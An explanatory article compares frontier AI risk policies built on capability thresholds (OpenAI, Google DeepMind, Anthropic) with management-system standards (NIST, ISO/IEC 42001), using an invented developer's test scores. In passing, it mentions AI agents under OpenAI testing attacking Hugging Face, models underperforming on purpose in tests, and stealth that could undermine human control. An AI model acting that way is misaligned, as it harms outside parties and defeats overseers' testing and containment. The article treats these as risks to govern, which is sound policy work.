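# Capability thresholds and management systems in frontier AI risk policy

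## Two ways to organise a frontier AI risk policy

A frontier AI risk policy is a written plan for keeping the most capable artificial intelligence models from causing severe harm. The companies that build these models write their own policies, and governments have begun to recommend them and, in a few places, to require them. The harms include a biological weapon that an amateur built with a model's advice, an attack on critical infrastructure, and a system that its makers can no longer control. Few of these harms have happened before, so policy writers lack the kind of record that aviation regulators have in past crashes. They have to prepare for abilities that perhaps no model has yet.

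There are two main ways to organise a frontier AI risk policy. One is to name dangerous abilities in advance and specify what must happen when a model reaches them. The other is to set up a standing process inside the organisation for finding, judging and treating risks, whatever they turn out to be. Most of the vocabulary for the first approach comes from AI developers and most of the vocabulary for the second from professional risk managers, and some words mean different things in each.

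### Basic terms

An AI model is a computer program that learned from data how to turn inputs into outputs, instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. "Frontier AI" is a looser term. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, use it for particularly capable general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also defines it by capability. That definition sets no minimum model size or training compute (the computing power used to train a model), and the boundary moves as the technology improves and as people give models new tools and permissions. Some laws do use training compute to decide which models they cover, since it is easy to count. But Bengio and colleagues point out that developers can now make a model more capable by using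 more compute when it answers, which a count of training compute does not include.

A dangerous capability is an ability that would let a user, or the model acting by itself, cause severe harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, surveyed its own members' policies in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). Three domains recur in the survey: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; help with serious cyber-attacks; and autonomous behaviour, including automating AI research.

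A model evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. It may be a set of exam questions, an attempt by a "red team" to make the model misbehave, or a trial that compares how well people do a task with and without the model. A safeguard is any measure that makes harm less likely or less severe. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, filter inputs and outputs, and check who their customers are. They also protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, because anyone who steals them can undo the refusal training.

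*Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the AI guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them. A yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 that 100,000 people die comes to ten expected deaths a year, the same as an accident that is certain to kill ten. Few people would treat these alike, which is a reason to consider likelihood and severity separately, and not only their product, when assessing catastrophic risks.

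ISO 31000, the general international standard on risk management, defines risk differently, as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". This covers good outcomes as well as bad ones, and the objectives are the organisation's own, so a company could follow it faithfully while mostly managing risks to itself. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) keep the general structure of ISO 31000 but prefer the definition in a safety guide, ISO/IEC Guide 51, where risk is the probability and severity of harm to people. That seems the right choice for frontier AI.

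### The two structures

A threshold policy sets out in advance what a developer must do if a model gains a particular dangerous ability. The level of ability that triggers these requirements is a capability threshold, and the promise to meet them is an if-then commitment. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea in 2023, explained it in a 2024 essay for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank. In his example, a model could coach a malicious person through making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer may release such a model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined person from getting that coaching, and must store the weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to get them. A developer that cannot do both should neither release nor keep the model. One political advantage is that people who expect this capability next year and people who expect it never to appear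 can agree to the same commitment, because its most demanding requirements apply only if the capability appears. The drawback is that the commitment covers only the dangers it names. Most developers' published policies on severe risk, called frontier safety frameworks, are organised around capability thresholds.

The other structure is a management system, which starts from whether the organisation reliably finds, judges and treats its risks. It specifies who is responsible for risk, how staff look for it, how they decide what is acceptable, who checks their work and how often the system is reviewed. It need not mention any particular dangerous capability, so it can cover risks that nobody listed, but an organisation can also run it conscientiously and still set its risk tolerance, the amount of risk it is prepared to accept, far too high. NIST does not prescribe a tolerance.

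NIST also provides for stopping, as threshold policies do. It says that where an AI system presents unacceptable risk, for instance where catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment should cease until the organisation can manage the risks. But the organisation decides at the time what counts as unacceptable, whereas under an if-then commitment it decides beforehand, in public, when it has less money at stake. Whether deciding beforehand makes a difference depends on how precise the threshold is and whether the developer can quietly rewrite it.

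### The steps of the risk process

Inside a management system for risk sits a cycle of steps. Standards differ somewhat in how they divide and name them, but the outline is stable:

1. Criteria: the organisation settles what it is assessing and the terms by which it will judge whether a risk is acceptable. In aviation the criterion is a number, less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.
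2. Identification: staff find and describe what could go wrong, including where the danger comes from and who would suffer.
3. Analysis: they estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, allowing for the safeguards already in place.
4. Evaluation: they compare the estimate with the criteria and decide whether to accept the risk, act on it or study it further.
5. Treatment: they change the risk, usually by adding safeguards, and estimate the residual risk, which is what remains afterwards.
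6. Review: they watch whether the safeguards work and whether the earlier estimates still hold, and go round again.

In ISO 31000, "treatment" includes passing a risk to someone else or accepting it. Ziosi and colleagues use "mitigation" instead in their 2026 paper to exclude options that do not reduce harm.

The fourth step, risk evaluation, causes the most confusion between the two vocabularies. When AI developers speak of "evaluations", they nearly always mean tests of a model, which belong to the third step, analysis. In the standards, risk evaluation is a judgement in which someone compares an estimated risk with the criteria and makes a decision. Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, warn that readers easily conflate the two. A policy with the line "we evaluate every model before release" could therefore promise a test, a decision about risk, or both,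 so its author should specify which.

According to the same memo, capability thresholds serve the same function in frontier safety frameworks as risk criteria do in the standards. The match is imperfect because a threshold usually describes an ability, while a criterion in the standards refers to consequences and likelihood.

### Standards, certificates and voluntary frameworks

An international standard is a document that experts agree on by consensus and a recognised body approves. The most relevant body here is ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, whose members are national standards institutes. It publishes its AI standards jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission, hence the prefix "ISO/IEC". Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. ISO reviews its standards every five years, but AI developers have revised their policies faster.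 The first frontier safety frameworks date from late 2023, and by June 2025 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each issued a second generation. Revising quickly is an advantage in this field, but it also lets a company weaken its policy quickly.

An independent firm audits an organisation against a standard and issues a certificate if the organisation meets it; ISO does not issue certificates itself. Companies can be certified against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, but not against ISO 31000, which only offers guidance. A certificate for a management system confirms that the organisation runs its processes as the standard requires, not that any particular model is safe.

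A voluntary framework is looser still. NIST is a US Department of Commerce agency that works on measurement and technical guidance and does not regulate AI companies. It wrote the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) for any organisation that wants to use it, and an organisation that ignores it breaks no rule. The web page for NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* describes 18 months of work with more than 240 organisations. Companies' own frontier safety frameworks also began as voluntary promises, but some laws now attach duties to them.

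### Main documents, January 2023 to February 2026

- January 2023: NIST publishes the AI Risk Management Framework 1.0, which it is now revising.
- 2023: ISO and IEC publish ISO/IEC 23894, on applying ISO 31000 to AI, and ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management systems.
- Late 2023: Anthropic and OpenAI publish the first frontier safety frameworks, and METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, publishes a primer on the idea.
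- November 2023: governments at the Bletchley Park summit in Britain issue a declaration on risks at the frontier of AI.
- May 2024: sixteen developers sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit and promise to publish frameworks.
- 2024: the European Union's AI Act enters into force, with duties for providers of general-purpose models.
- 2024: NIST adds a profile of its framework for generative AI.
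- December 2024: seventeen Chinese companies make safety pledges through China's AI Industry Alliance.
- 2025: the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice appears, a voluntary route to complying with the AI Act.
- 2025: China issues version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework.
- 2025: California enacts SB 53, a law on transparency about safety frameworks and on incident reports.
- February 2026: the second International AI Safety Report surveys the field.

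Ziosi and colleagues (2026) observe that most AI-specific risk standards were developed for systems built for one purpose, before general-purpose models arrived. An assessment that starts from a system's intended use is hard to apply to a model that people use for nearly everything.

### An invented developer

In an invented example, a developer tests each of its models on 100 questions about dangerous biology. Its last model scored 40 and its new one scores 60. Its policy sets an alert line at 55, which triggers fuller testing, and a capability threshold at 70, where stated safeguards must be in place or work must stop. The new model is between the two, so the developer must do fuller testing now, but the if-then commitment doesn't yet require new safeguards.

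If the 100 questions are a random draw from a much larger pool, the standard error of the 60 per cent score is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 5 points, which gives a 95 per cent range of roughly 50 to 70. On a different hundred questions, the same model might have scored below the alert line or close to the threshold.

Besides its statistical limits, the test only approximates the ideal experiment described in the Carnegie Endowment essay, in which novices try to make and release a real weapon with the model's help while a control group tries without it. Nobody can run that experiment. Researchers can approximate it in a laboratory with a harmless substitute, but this is slow and fairly expensive. Most developers rely on question tests, which are quick but give the model an easier task than helping a novice make a weapon. A poor score is therefore fairly good evidence that a model is not dangerous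 in this way, provided that the testers made a serious effort to get its best performance. A good score is weaker evidence of danger, since the model may have memorised similar questions or may know facts without being able to coach anyone. Question tests are best used to clear weak models and send strong ones on to the laboratory test, which is the purpose of an alert line.

The invented developer's alert line could fail to give warning, though, because it is only 15 points below the threshold and the developer's last model scored 20 points higher than the one before. A model that scored 54 would raise no alert, and a successor with the same gain would score 74, past the threshold. The gap is enough only if the developer tests during training as well as at the end, often enough that a model cannot cross the whole gap between two tests.

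Someone judging the invented developer by its management system would first ask who chose 70 and on what grounds, who can overrule it, and whether anyone looked for dangers outside biology. They would also treat the 60 as one input to an estimate of risk. Suppose the developer could either give the new model to 200 vetted researchers or publish its weights for anyone to download. The model evaluation gives 60 in both cases, but the risk evaluation might well differ, because far more people could use a downloadable model, and they could strip out its refusals.

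## Writing a capability threshold and the response it triggers

A company that writes an if-then commitment has to settle how the harm would happen, which capability makes it possible, how to test for that capability, where to put the alert line, which safeguards each threshold requires, when work must stop, and who decides. It should answer these questions in roughly that order, because staff who pick a test before anyone has described the harm will probably pick one that is easy to run.

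Two current policies supply wording for nearly every step: the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called its framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but it has since announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it will revise the framework. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which Anthropic rewrote in February 2026, is an older example.

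### Why decide in advance

Karnofsky argued in a Carnegie Endowment essay that if-then commitments let a company prepare for a risk without slowing its work before the risk exists. A developer that promises to lock down any model able to guide someone through making a weapon gives up very little today if its models can't do that. It has to pay to run tests and plan the safeguards, but that costs little compared with delaying a product. However, the argument works only if the alert line is set so that the company learns of the danger in time to build the safeguards.

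He also argued that the company settles the rule before it comes under commercial pressure. By the time a model is finished, the developer has paid for the training, customers are waiting, and a rival may be weeks from releasing something similar. Anyone deciding then whether the model is too dangerous has strong reasons to conclude that it isn't. A public rule from two years earlier lets outsiders see if the company gives in to those reasons, though it doesn't remove them.

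An obvious objection to writing rules early is that people know the least about the danger then. Anthropic responded in 2023 with AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modeled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Each level paired a description of what models could do with the security and release measures they needed. ASL-2 covered the models of the day. ASL-3 was for models that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, compared with search engines or textbooks, or that showed early signs of acting autonomously. Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined until it knew more, and promised to write the tests for each new level by the time it had models at the level below. The drawback is that the company writes the rules for the most dangerous models last, when such models are close and the pressure is high, which is the situation Karnofsky wanted to avoid.

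Other companies' policies have similar contents. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the published policies. The recurring elements are capability thresholds, protection of model weights, safeguards on deployment, conditions for halting deployment or development, a serious effort to draw out a model's full ability in tests, a schedule for testing, accountability, and provisions for updating the policy. Companies can make very different commitments under the same element. METR found provisions on accountability and on updates in twelve policies, including those of Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

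### How the harm would come about

Drafting starts with a threat model, which describes who would do the harm, how the AI model would help them and what would follow. The invented developer's threat model might describe a person with some laboratory training but no experience of weapons, who grows and releases a known pathogen after the AI model corrects their mistakes one by one. The danger in this scenario comes more from the troubleshooting than from the facts the AI model supplies, so a test of facts alone would miss much of it.

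A company also needs a rule for which threat models deserve a threshold. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria. The capability must have a plausible causal path to the harm, and it must be measurable. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The harm must also be "net new", meaning nobody could cause it at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021. Finally, the harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

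Three areas meet OpenAI's criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cyber-attacks, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of research topics, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. The same list includes a model's ability to pursue a long task without human direction and to underperform on purpose in tests. Google DeepMind, by contrast, keeps nuclear and radiological weapons in scope and has a threshold for harmful manipulation, which it labels exploratory.

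The case for OpenAI's narrower list is that a threshold nobody can measure triggers no response, yet readers may mistake it for protection. The case against it is that being hard to test for doesn't make a danger smaller, and a company has less reason to develop a test for a danger its policy leaves out. Labelling a threshold exploratory is a fair compromise if the policy also gives a date by which the company will confirm or drop it, which Google DeepMind's policy does not.

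### Naming the capability

Google DeepMind starts from a threat model and identifies the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to cause the harm. It calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels, which are lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. It dropped "low" and "medium" in 2025 because it did not use them in its work.

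| Area | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | High: gives novices meaningful help in making known threats. Critical: lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a threat from start to finish without people | Tracked: creates a material risk of attacks with significant harm. Critical: helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm at severe scale |
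| Cyber-attacks | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the finding and exploiting of useful flaws. Critical: does this for unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without people, or runs new kinds of attack from a general goal | Critical: helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm at severe scale |
| AI research | High: equals a strong mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher. Critical: fully automates AI research | Critical: has substantially accelerated AI progress; at a higher level, can replace any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost |
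| Other | None | Tracked: enough stealth and awareness of its situation that it might undermine human control. Critical (exploratory): systematic manipulation in high-stakes settings |

The policies use the word "critical" differently, which can mislead readers who compare them. In biology, Google DeepMind's Critical level concerns help for people with modest resources, so it is closer to OpenAI's High level than to OpenAI's Critical level.

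OpenAI's High threshold for biology is the better model for a drafter. It specifies who gets the help (someone with a basic technical background), what they can then do (make a known threat), and the comparison (unlimited access to the tools of 2021). The fixed year matters because, if a company compared each model only with the one before, small steps could add up to a large increase in capability without any single step looking dangerous. Google DeepMind uses a similar baseline, a world without generative AI, but defines the rest of its threshold by outcome, "additional expected harm at severe scale". Deciding whether a model has reached this level therefore means estimating a risk, which is closer to what a policy is ultimately meant to limit but harder to measure by testing the model.

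Some thresholds for AI research rely on signs that may appear too late to be useful. One of OpenAI's signs of Critical self-improvement is that a model has produced a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anyone could check that, but only after the dangerous period had lasted for months. OpenAI also gives an earlier sign, "a superhuman research-scientist agent", but doesn't say how to recognise one. Google DeepMind's acceleration threshold likewise applies once a model "has been used" to speed up progress. A drafter who has only a late sign should require safeguards at a lower threshold, as OpenAI partly does by requiring stronger security at High.

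The invented developer might first define its threshold as "a model that could meaningfully help a bad actor cause harm". No test can settle whether a model meets that definition, since even a search engine might. A much better second draft might require that novices with the model succeed twice as often as novices without it, in a laboratory trial with a harmless substitute. This can still fail if the trial is small. If two of 20 people succeed without the model and four of 20 succeed with it, the rate has doubled, but the difference could easily be luck. The clause therefore also needs a rule for unclear results. The invented developer's rule is that a score of 70 on the question test counts as reaching the threshold unless a trial large enough to give a clear result shows otherwise.

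### Choosing the tests

OpenAI uses two kinds of tests. It can run automated tests on every model, and these have "indicative thresholds", performance levels set in advance that suggest the model may have reached a capability threshold. "Deep dives" are slower and include expert red-teaming and laboratory studies. The biology tests cover five stages, from the idea for a weapon through acquiring materials to releasing it.

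A test measures danger only if the testers get the model to do its best. OpenAI tests at the highest settings, using a version of the model that almost never refuses and the best available supporting software. It says that testers should also match their effort to the access users will have, for instance by training the model further if the company plans to release its weights. It still treats the result as a lower bound, because people keep finding new ways to get more out of a finished model. Google DeepMind also tests with supporting software and extra computing power. For AI research, it adds evidence from its own work, reasoning that no outsider is likely to try harder than Google to speed up AI research with its models.

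In the invented example, the developer adds 10 points to every score to allow for tests that draw out too little of the model's ability. Its new model scored 60, so the adjusted score is 70 and the threshold counts as reached. The developer must therefore have the safeguards in place or stop, whereas the unadjusted score would only have required further testing.

This allowance is separate from sampling error. Using 400 questions instead of 100 would cut the standard error from about 5 points to about 2.5, but the score could still be too low if the tester didn't know how to prompt the model well. The developer can justify its 10 points only from experience, for example by giving an old model to a fresh team and seeing how many points the team adds. If the developer has never done that, the 10 points are a guess, though still better than making no allowance.

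Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind publishes a pass mark in its framework. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique, notes that the document has no details of the capability tests. OpenAI's final finding rests on "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", and Google DeepMind accepts that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". Relying on judgement has some merit, because tests go stale within months and a fixed pass mark on a flawed test would force a bad decision. But if-then commitments were meant to limit judgement at launch time. A company could keep the judgement and still bind itself by publishing the pass mark for each model before testing and explaining any departure from it. If the tests are too sensitive to publish, it could deposit them with an outside evaluator.

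### The alert line

The 10-point allowance raises the score of the hypothetical developer's last model from 40 to 50 and that of its new one from 60 to 70. The last model was below the alert line at 55 and the new one is at the threshold, so the developer had no warning.

If each model is tested once and scores rise 20 points from one model to the next, a model that scores at least 50 but under 55 is followed by one that scores at least 70, so no score falls in the 15-point gap between 55 and 70. If the last score below 55 is equally likely to be anywhere from 35 to 55, this happens a quarter of the time.

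If scores rise evenly, testing twice per model cuts the rise between tests to 10 points. A model that scores just under 55 will then score just under 65 at the next test, which is above the alert line but below the threshold. In general, the gap between the alert line and the threshold must be at least as large as the biggest rise between two tests. But if 16 of the 20 points come in the first half of training, a score of 54 becomes 70 at the next test, which is past the threshold. Chance can also keep a model's score below the alert line. On a test of 100 questions, a model whose true score is 60 will score below 55 about one time in seven.

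A warning is also useless if it leaves no time to act. Suppose the invented developer finishes a model every six months, so scores rise by about 3.3 points a month. If it tests every three months, it may learn up to three months late that a model has passed the alert line, and building the safeguards takes another six months. The line must therefore be nine months of progress, or 30 points, below the threshold, which puts it at 40. If the line were at 55, the developer would have about six weeks to build the safeguards in the worst case.

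Google DeepMind (2024) promised in the first version of its framework to test often enough to get notice before a model reached a critical level. The current version has "alert thresholds" to flag when a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up, Google DeepMind may test more often or move the alert threshold, which are the two remedies in the arithmetic above. However, it does not commit to a testing interval or a minimum gap, and it describes its alert thresholds as only "marginally" earlier than the critical levels. Anthropic's 2023 policy, by contrast, required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) and every three months to catch improvements made after training.

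In Google DeepMind's version, when a model passes an alert threshold, the company may respond by moving the threshold, provided that it judges the risk acceptable and the critical level still distant. That is the right response if the test turned out to be too easy, but it also lets a company disable its own warning. A drafter who copies this provision should require someone outside the model's team to approve the change and record the reason.

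A model that meets one of OpenAI's indicative thresholds may already have reached a capability threshold, and OpenAI has no separate line that triggers an earlier alert. It instead promises to start work on safeguards when a model "appears likely to cross" a capability threshold, so early warning depends on the accuracy of OpenAI's forecasts.

### Fixing the safeguards

At OpenAI, a model that reaches the High threshold in any area needs stronger protection against theft. In biology and cyber, it also needs safeguards against misuse before outside release. In cyber, large-scale use inside the company also requires safeguards against the model itself misbehaving. For most models at the Critical threshold, OpenAI has not yet specified what protections would be enough, and its framework calls for a halt until it does.

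Google DeepMind recommends a security level for each of its Critical levels, using a scale from RAND, a US research organisation, that rises with the strength of the attackers a company must keep out. It recommends level 2, with additions against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, for models that give dangerous help with weapons, cyber-attacks or manipulation. It recommends level 3 for models that speed up AI research and level 4 for models that could automate it. Google DeepMind also gives its reasons, which is unusual and helpful because readers can dispute reasons much more easily than a bare number. For cyber-attacks, it expects defenders to adapt if thieves steal a model, and concludes that the innovation lost through stronger security would outweigh the benefits.

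A drafter can write a safeguard as a measure, a goal or an argument. Measures are the easiest to check. OpenAI requires that staff use multi-factor authentication and that responders be on call around the clock, and an auditor could quickly confirm both. But most large technology firms already do these things, and a company could do them all and still have its model weights stolen by a capable attacker. Goals last longer, which is presumably why Google DeepMind adopts RAND's goals and principles but leaves out the concrete benchmarks, though goals also give an outsider little to inspect.

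A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind requires one when a model reaches a Critical level. OpenAI has a similar document, the Safeguards Report, and asks staff to set a measure of success for every safeguard. A safety case fits the model being assessed better than a list of requirements written years earlier. Its weakness is that the company writing it wants to release the model.

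Both frameworks are vague about how much safeguards must reduce risk. OpenAI's safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and Google DeepMind's must bring it to "an acceptable level". Neither framework gives a quantity, and OpenAI adds that its examples of safeguards are not a definitive checklist, so nobody could show that either company had broken its promise.

The invented developer might write that "strong protections against misuse" will be in place at 70. A checkable version would read, "Before release, 30 outside testers will each spend 40 hours trying to get past the safeguards, and none will obtain a complete answer to any of 20 listed requests." Even if none of the 30 succeeds, the true success rate among similar people could be as high as about 10 per cent. With only five testers, it could be 45 per cent. But a reader can judge how much assurance the promise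 gives, and can argue that 30 testers are too few.

Both companies also allow themselves to weaken safeguards in response to rivals. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind can find its security adequate if it matches that of other models with similar capabilities, and it need not announce this. Such clauses have a reasonable basis: if anyone can already download an equally dangerous model with no protections, one company's strict safeguards prevent little harm. But each developer can justify weaker safeguards by citing the other's, and under a matching rule a single careless company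 sets the standard for everyone. OpenAI's conditions at least make any weakening public and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

### When work must stop

Stopping can mean withholding a model from customers, keeping it from the company's own staff, or ending its training. OpenAI holds back release at the High threshold and promises to "halt further development" at Critical. Google DeepMind makes release conditional on safeguards, and for AI research capabilities it extends this condition to high-risk internal uses, such as automating AI research. It does not explicitly promise to halt training, and the only condition it sets for further training is that it finds the security of the weights adequate.

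Rules for models able to attack other systems need to apply before release. The argument for concentrating on release is that most misuse requires access, and staff are fewer and better vetted than the public. Google DeepMind judges that background checks and access restrictions deal with misuse by insiders. But these measures don't help if the danger comes from the model itself. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later concluded in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that nobody should rely on isolated test environments alone to contain highly capable models.

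OpenAI's halt clause has two easily fixed flaws. It applies until OpenAI has "specified" safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, so on a literal reading the company could resume once it had written the standard down. Elsewhere, the framework requires the safeguards themselves during development, and the clause should too. The clause also leaves open what "further development" includes. OpenAI had to interpret the phrase in August 2026, when it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its coming model, Astra. It paused one kind of training for two weeks, kept its largest run on hold, and let Astra work continue where it met the strictest security rules. Under the clause's wording, that could count as a halt with exceptions or as no halt at all.

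"Cannot rule out" is a reasonable trigger because it puts the burden of proof on the company, which has the model and the money to test it. But as models improve, the trigger will be met in nearly every case, because tests that once ruled out a danger will no longer do so. A company that adopts it should expect to reach its stopping conditions early and needs to have safeguards ready.

OpenAI has since been moving towards requiring a case for safety before work continues, whereas a threshold rule lets work continue until evidence of danger stops it. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward. By November OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from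 research to internal use, and again before outside release. Reviewing every stage protects better against dangers that no threshold names, but it also slows harmless models, which removes part of what Karnofsky saw as the attraction of if-then commitments.

### Who decides

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a delegate then decides. A board committee can review the decision, and the full board can reverse it. OpenAI acknowledges that company leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without the group. Employees can ask for a summary of the results and the recommendation, and can report suspected breaches.

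Google DeepMind gives the decision to "the appropriate governance function" and describes its governance in one short paragraph, without naming a body or position. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary in an online newsletter, welcomes the new Tracked levels but calls the governance section thin and the framework too reliant on internal judgement. The criticism is fair, because readers of OpenAI's framework can at least identify who would be answerable for a bad decision.

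A chief executive can act quickly and has the most information, but is also responsible for revenue. A board committee is less involved in the launch but depends on management for information. An outside evaluator has the least to gain from a release if it doesn't depend on the company for income, but it may lack access or staff. For a threshold with a clear test, it seems sensible for an outsider to report whether the model reached the threshold and for the company to decide what follows. Someone who wants to launch the model then can't also decide that its score fell just short.

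A company should take the same care when changing the policy. OpenAI reviews its framework at least once a year, and its leadership decides on changes through the ordinary process. Google DeepMind also reviews at least yearly, and sooner if it has reason to doubt the framework or its own compliance. Both companies need to be able to revise their frameworks because the tests and the threats keep changing. But a threshold doesn't commit a company in advance if the company can raise it in the week a model reaches it. The invented developer could add a rule that any change loosening the 70, the 10-point allowance or the safeguards applies only to models whose training begins after the company publishes the change.

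## Running a risk management system under NIST and ISO/IEC 42001

The hypothetical developer now has a rule for biology. At a score of 70, it must have specified safeguards in place or stop work. It still has no procedure for noticing dangers outside biology, checking that staff ran the tests on time, or deciding how much risk is too much. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and the ISO/IEC 42001 standard deal mostly with these matters.

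### NIST's four functions

NIST divides the work into four functions (Govern, Map, Measure and Manage), which contain 19 categories and 72 subcategories. Each subcategory describes a condition that should hold, usually in one sentence. For instance, Map 1.5 reads in full: "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented." NIST lets each organisation choose its own method and offers suggestions in a separate Playbook.

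The Govern function applies to the whole organisation and covers policies, training, an inventory of AI systems and procedures for retiring them. Govern 2.3 makes executives responsible for decisions about the risks of developing and deploying a system. The other three functions can apply to one system at a time. In Map, staff work out what a system is for, who will use it and whom it could hurt, and estimate how likely and how large each effect would be. Measure covers testing, which should involve outside assessors or experts who did not build the system. In Manage, the organisation ranks the risks, responds to them and prepares for incidents, including by having a way to switch the system off.

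After Map, the organisation should know enough to make an initial decision on whether to build the system. Under Manage 1.1, it decides again whether to go ahead, using test results. An if-then commitment usually has no equivalent of the first decision, because it assumes the company will build the model and starts from the capabilities the model turns out to have.

Measure 2.6 is the closest the framework comes to a threshold. Before deployment, the organisation should show that the system is safe and that "its residual negative risk does not exceed the risk tolerance". On paper this is stricter than a threshold policy, which lets a developer release a model unless tests show a dangerous ability. How strict it is in practice depends on the tolerance in Map 1.5, which the organisation sets itself.

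The framework also covers risks that nobody can test for. Under Measure 1.1, organisations document the risks they will not or cannot measure, and under Measure 3.2 they consider ways of tracking risks for which no metrics exist yet. OpenAI did something like what Measure 1.1 describes when it moved nuclear weapons to a list of research topics. To satisfy Measure 3.2, it would also need some way of tracking the risk, perhaps through regular advice from people with security clearance.

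NIST says that its actions are not a checklist, and it lets organisations choose among the categories. A company that writes "we follow the NIST AI RMF" in its policy therefore commits to very little. A drafter can do better by using NIST's Current Profile, which records what the organisation does now, and Target Profile, which records what it intends to do. Under Measure 1.3, the invented developer's Current Profile might record that it uses no outside assessor, and its Target Profile that it will use one before every release. A year later, anyone with both documents could see whether the developer had made that change.

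### The generative AI profile

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a companion volume on generative AI, applies the four functions to systems that produce text, images and other content. It lists twelve risks, including help with weapons, help with cyber-attacks, confident false statements, leaks of personal data, biased outputs, copyright problems and abusive images. For each subcategory it covers, it suggests actions and lists the risks each action addresses.

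Some of the actions come close to a threshold policy. Under Govern 1.3, NIST suggests that organisations:

- set minimum thresholds for performance or assurance, and review them when deciding whether to deploy;
- write a test plan and a response policy for weapons and cyber capabilities before developing highly capable models;
- devise a plan to halt development or deployment of a system whose risk is unacceptable.

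A company that did all of this would have most of the parts of an if-then commitment, including the advance timing, but NIST doesn't connect them. The plan to halt applies when risk is "unacceptable", and the company would have to specify for itself how that relates to the thresholds and test results. NIST also makes two suggestions that are useful to a drafter because developers' own policies often omit them. They are to involve national security professionals when a system may raise national security risks, and to protect whistleblowers who reasonably believe that the organisation is breaking the law or creating a well-substantiated danger to the public.

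NIST limited the profile to risks with an existing evidence base in 2024 and left out speculative risks from more advanced future systems. Its twelve risks do not include models escaping human control or automating AI research, although OpenAI and Google DeepMind both have thresholds for automated AI research. NIST also reported that the language models of that time had given attackers minimal help with biological weapons beyond what ordinary search engines offered.

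A measurement agency has good reason to stay close to the evidence, since a list of every conceivable danger would be long and companies could do little with most of it. However, severe risks are the ones companies most need to prepare for before the evidence exists, so the profile is weakest where frontier developers need it most. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* describes separate draft guidance for developers of the most capable models, which NIST's US AI Safety Institute published in the same batch of documents.

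### From leadership to corrective action in ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 appeared in December 2023. ISO's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023) describes it as the world's first standard for AI management systems. It applies to organisations of any size that provide or use AI. Its numbering and much of its text match ISO's other management system standards, such as those for quality and information security, so a company that already follows one of these can extend its existing system.

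The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, which the Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Requirements Explained* identifies as the part auditors check. The right-hand column below shows how the invented developer might meet them.

| Clause | What the organisation must do | The invented developer |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Context | Settle what the system covers and whose needs matter | Covers every model from the start of training; counts the public as an interested party |
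| 5. Leadership | Adopt an AI policy and assign roles | The chief executive signs the policy and names a head of risk |
| 6. Planning | Set risk criteria, assess risks, choose controls | Sets a tolerance in expected deaths a year |
| 7. Support | Provide money, skilled staff and reliable records | Hires two biologists and keeps every test result |
| 8. Operation | Carry out the plans and repeat the assessments | Tests every three months |
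| 9. Performance evaluation | Monitor, audit internally, and hold a management review | Someone outside the test team compares test dates with the plan |
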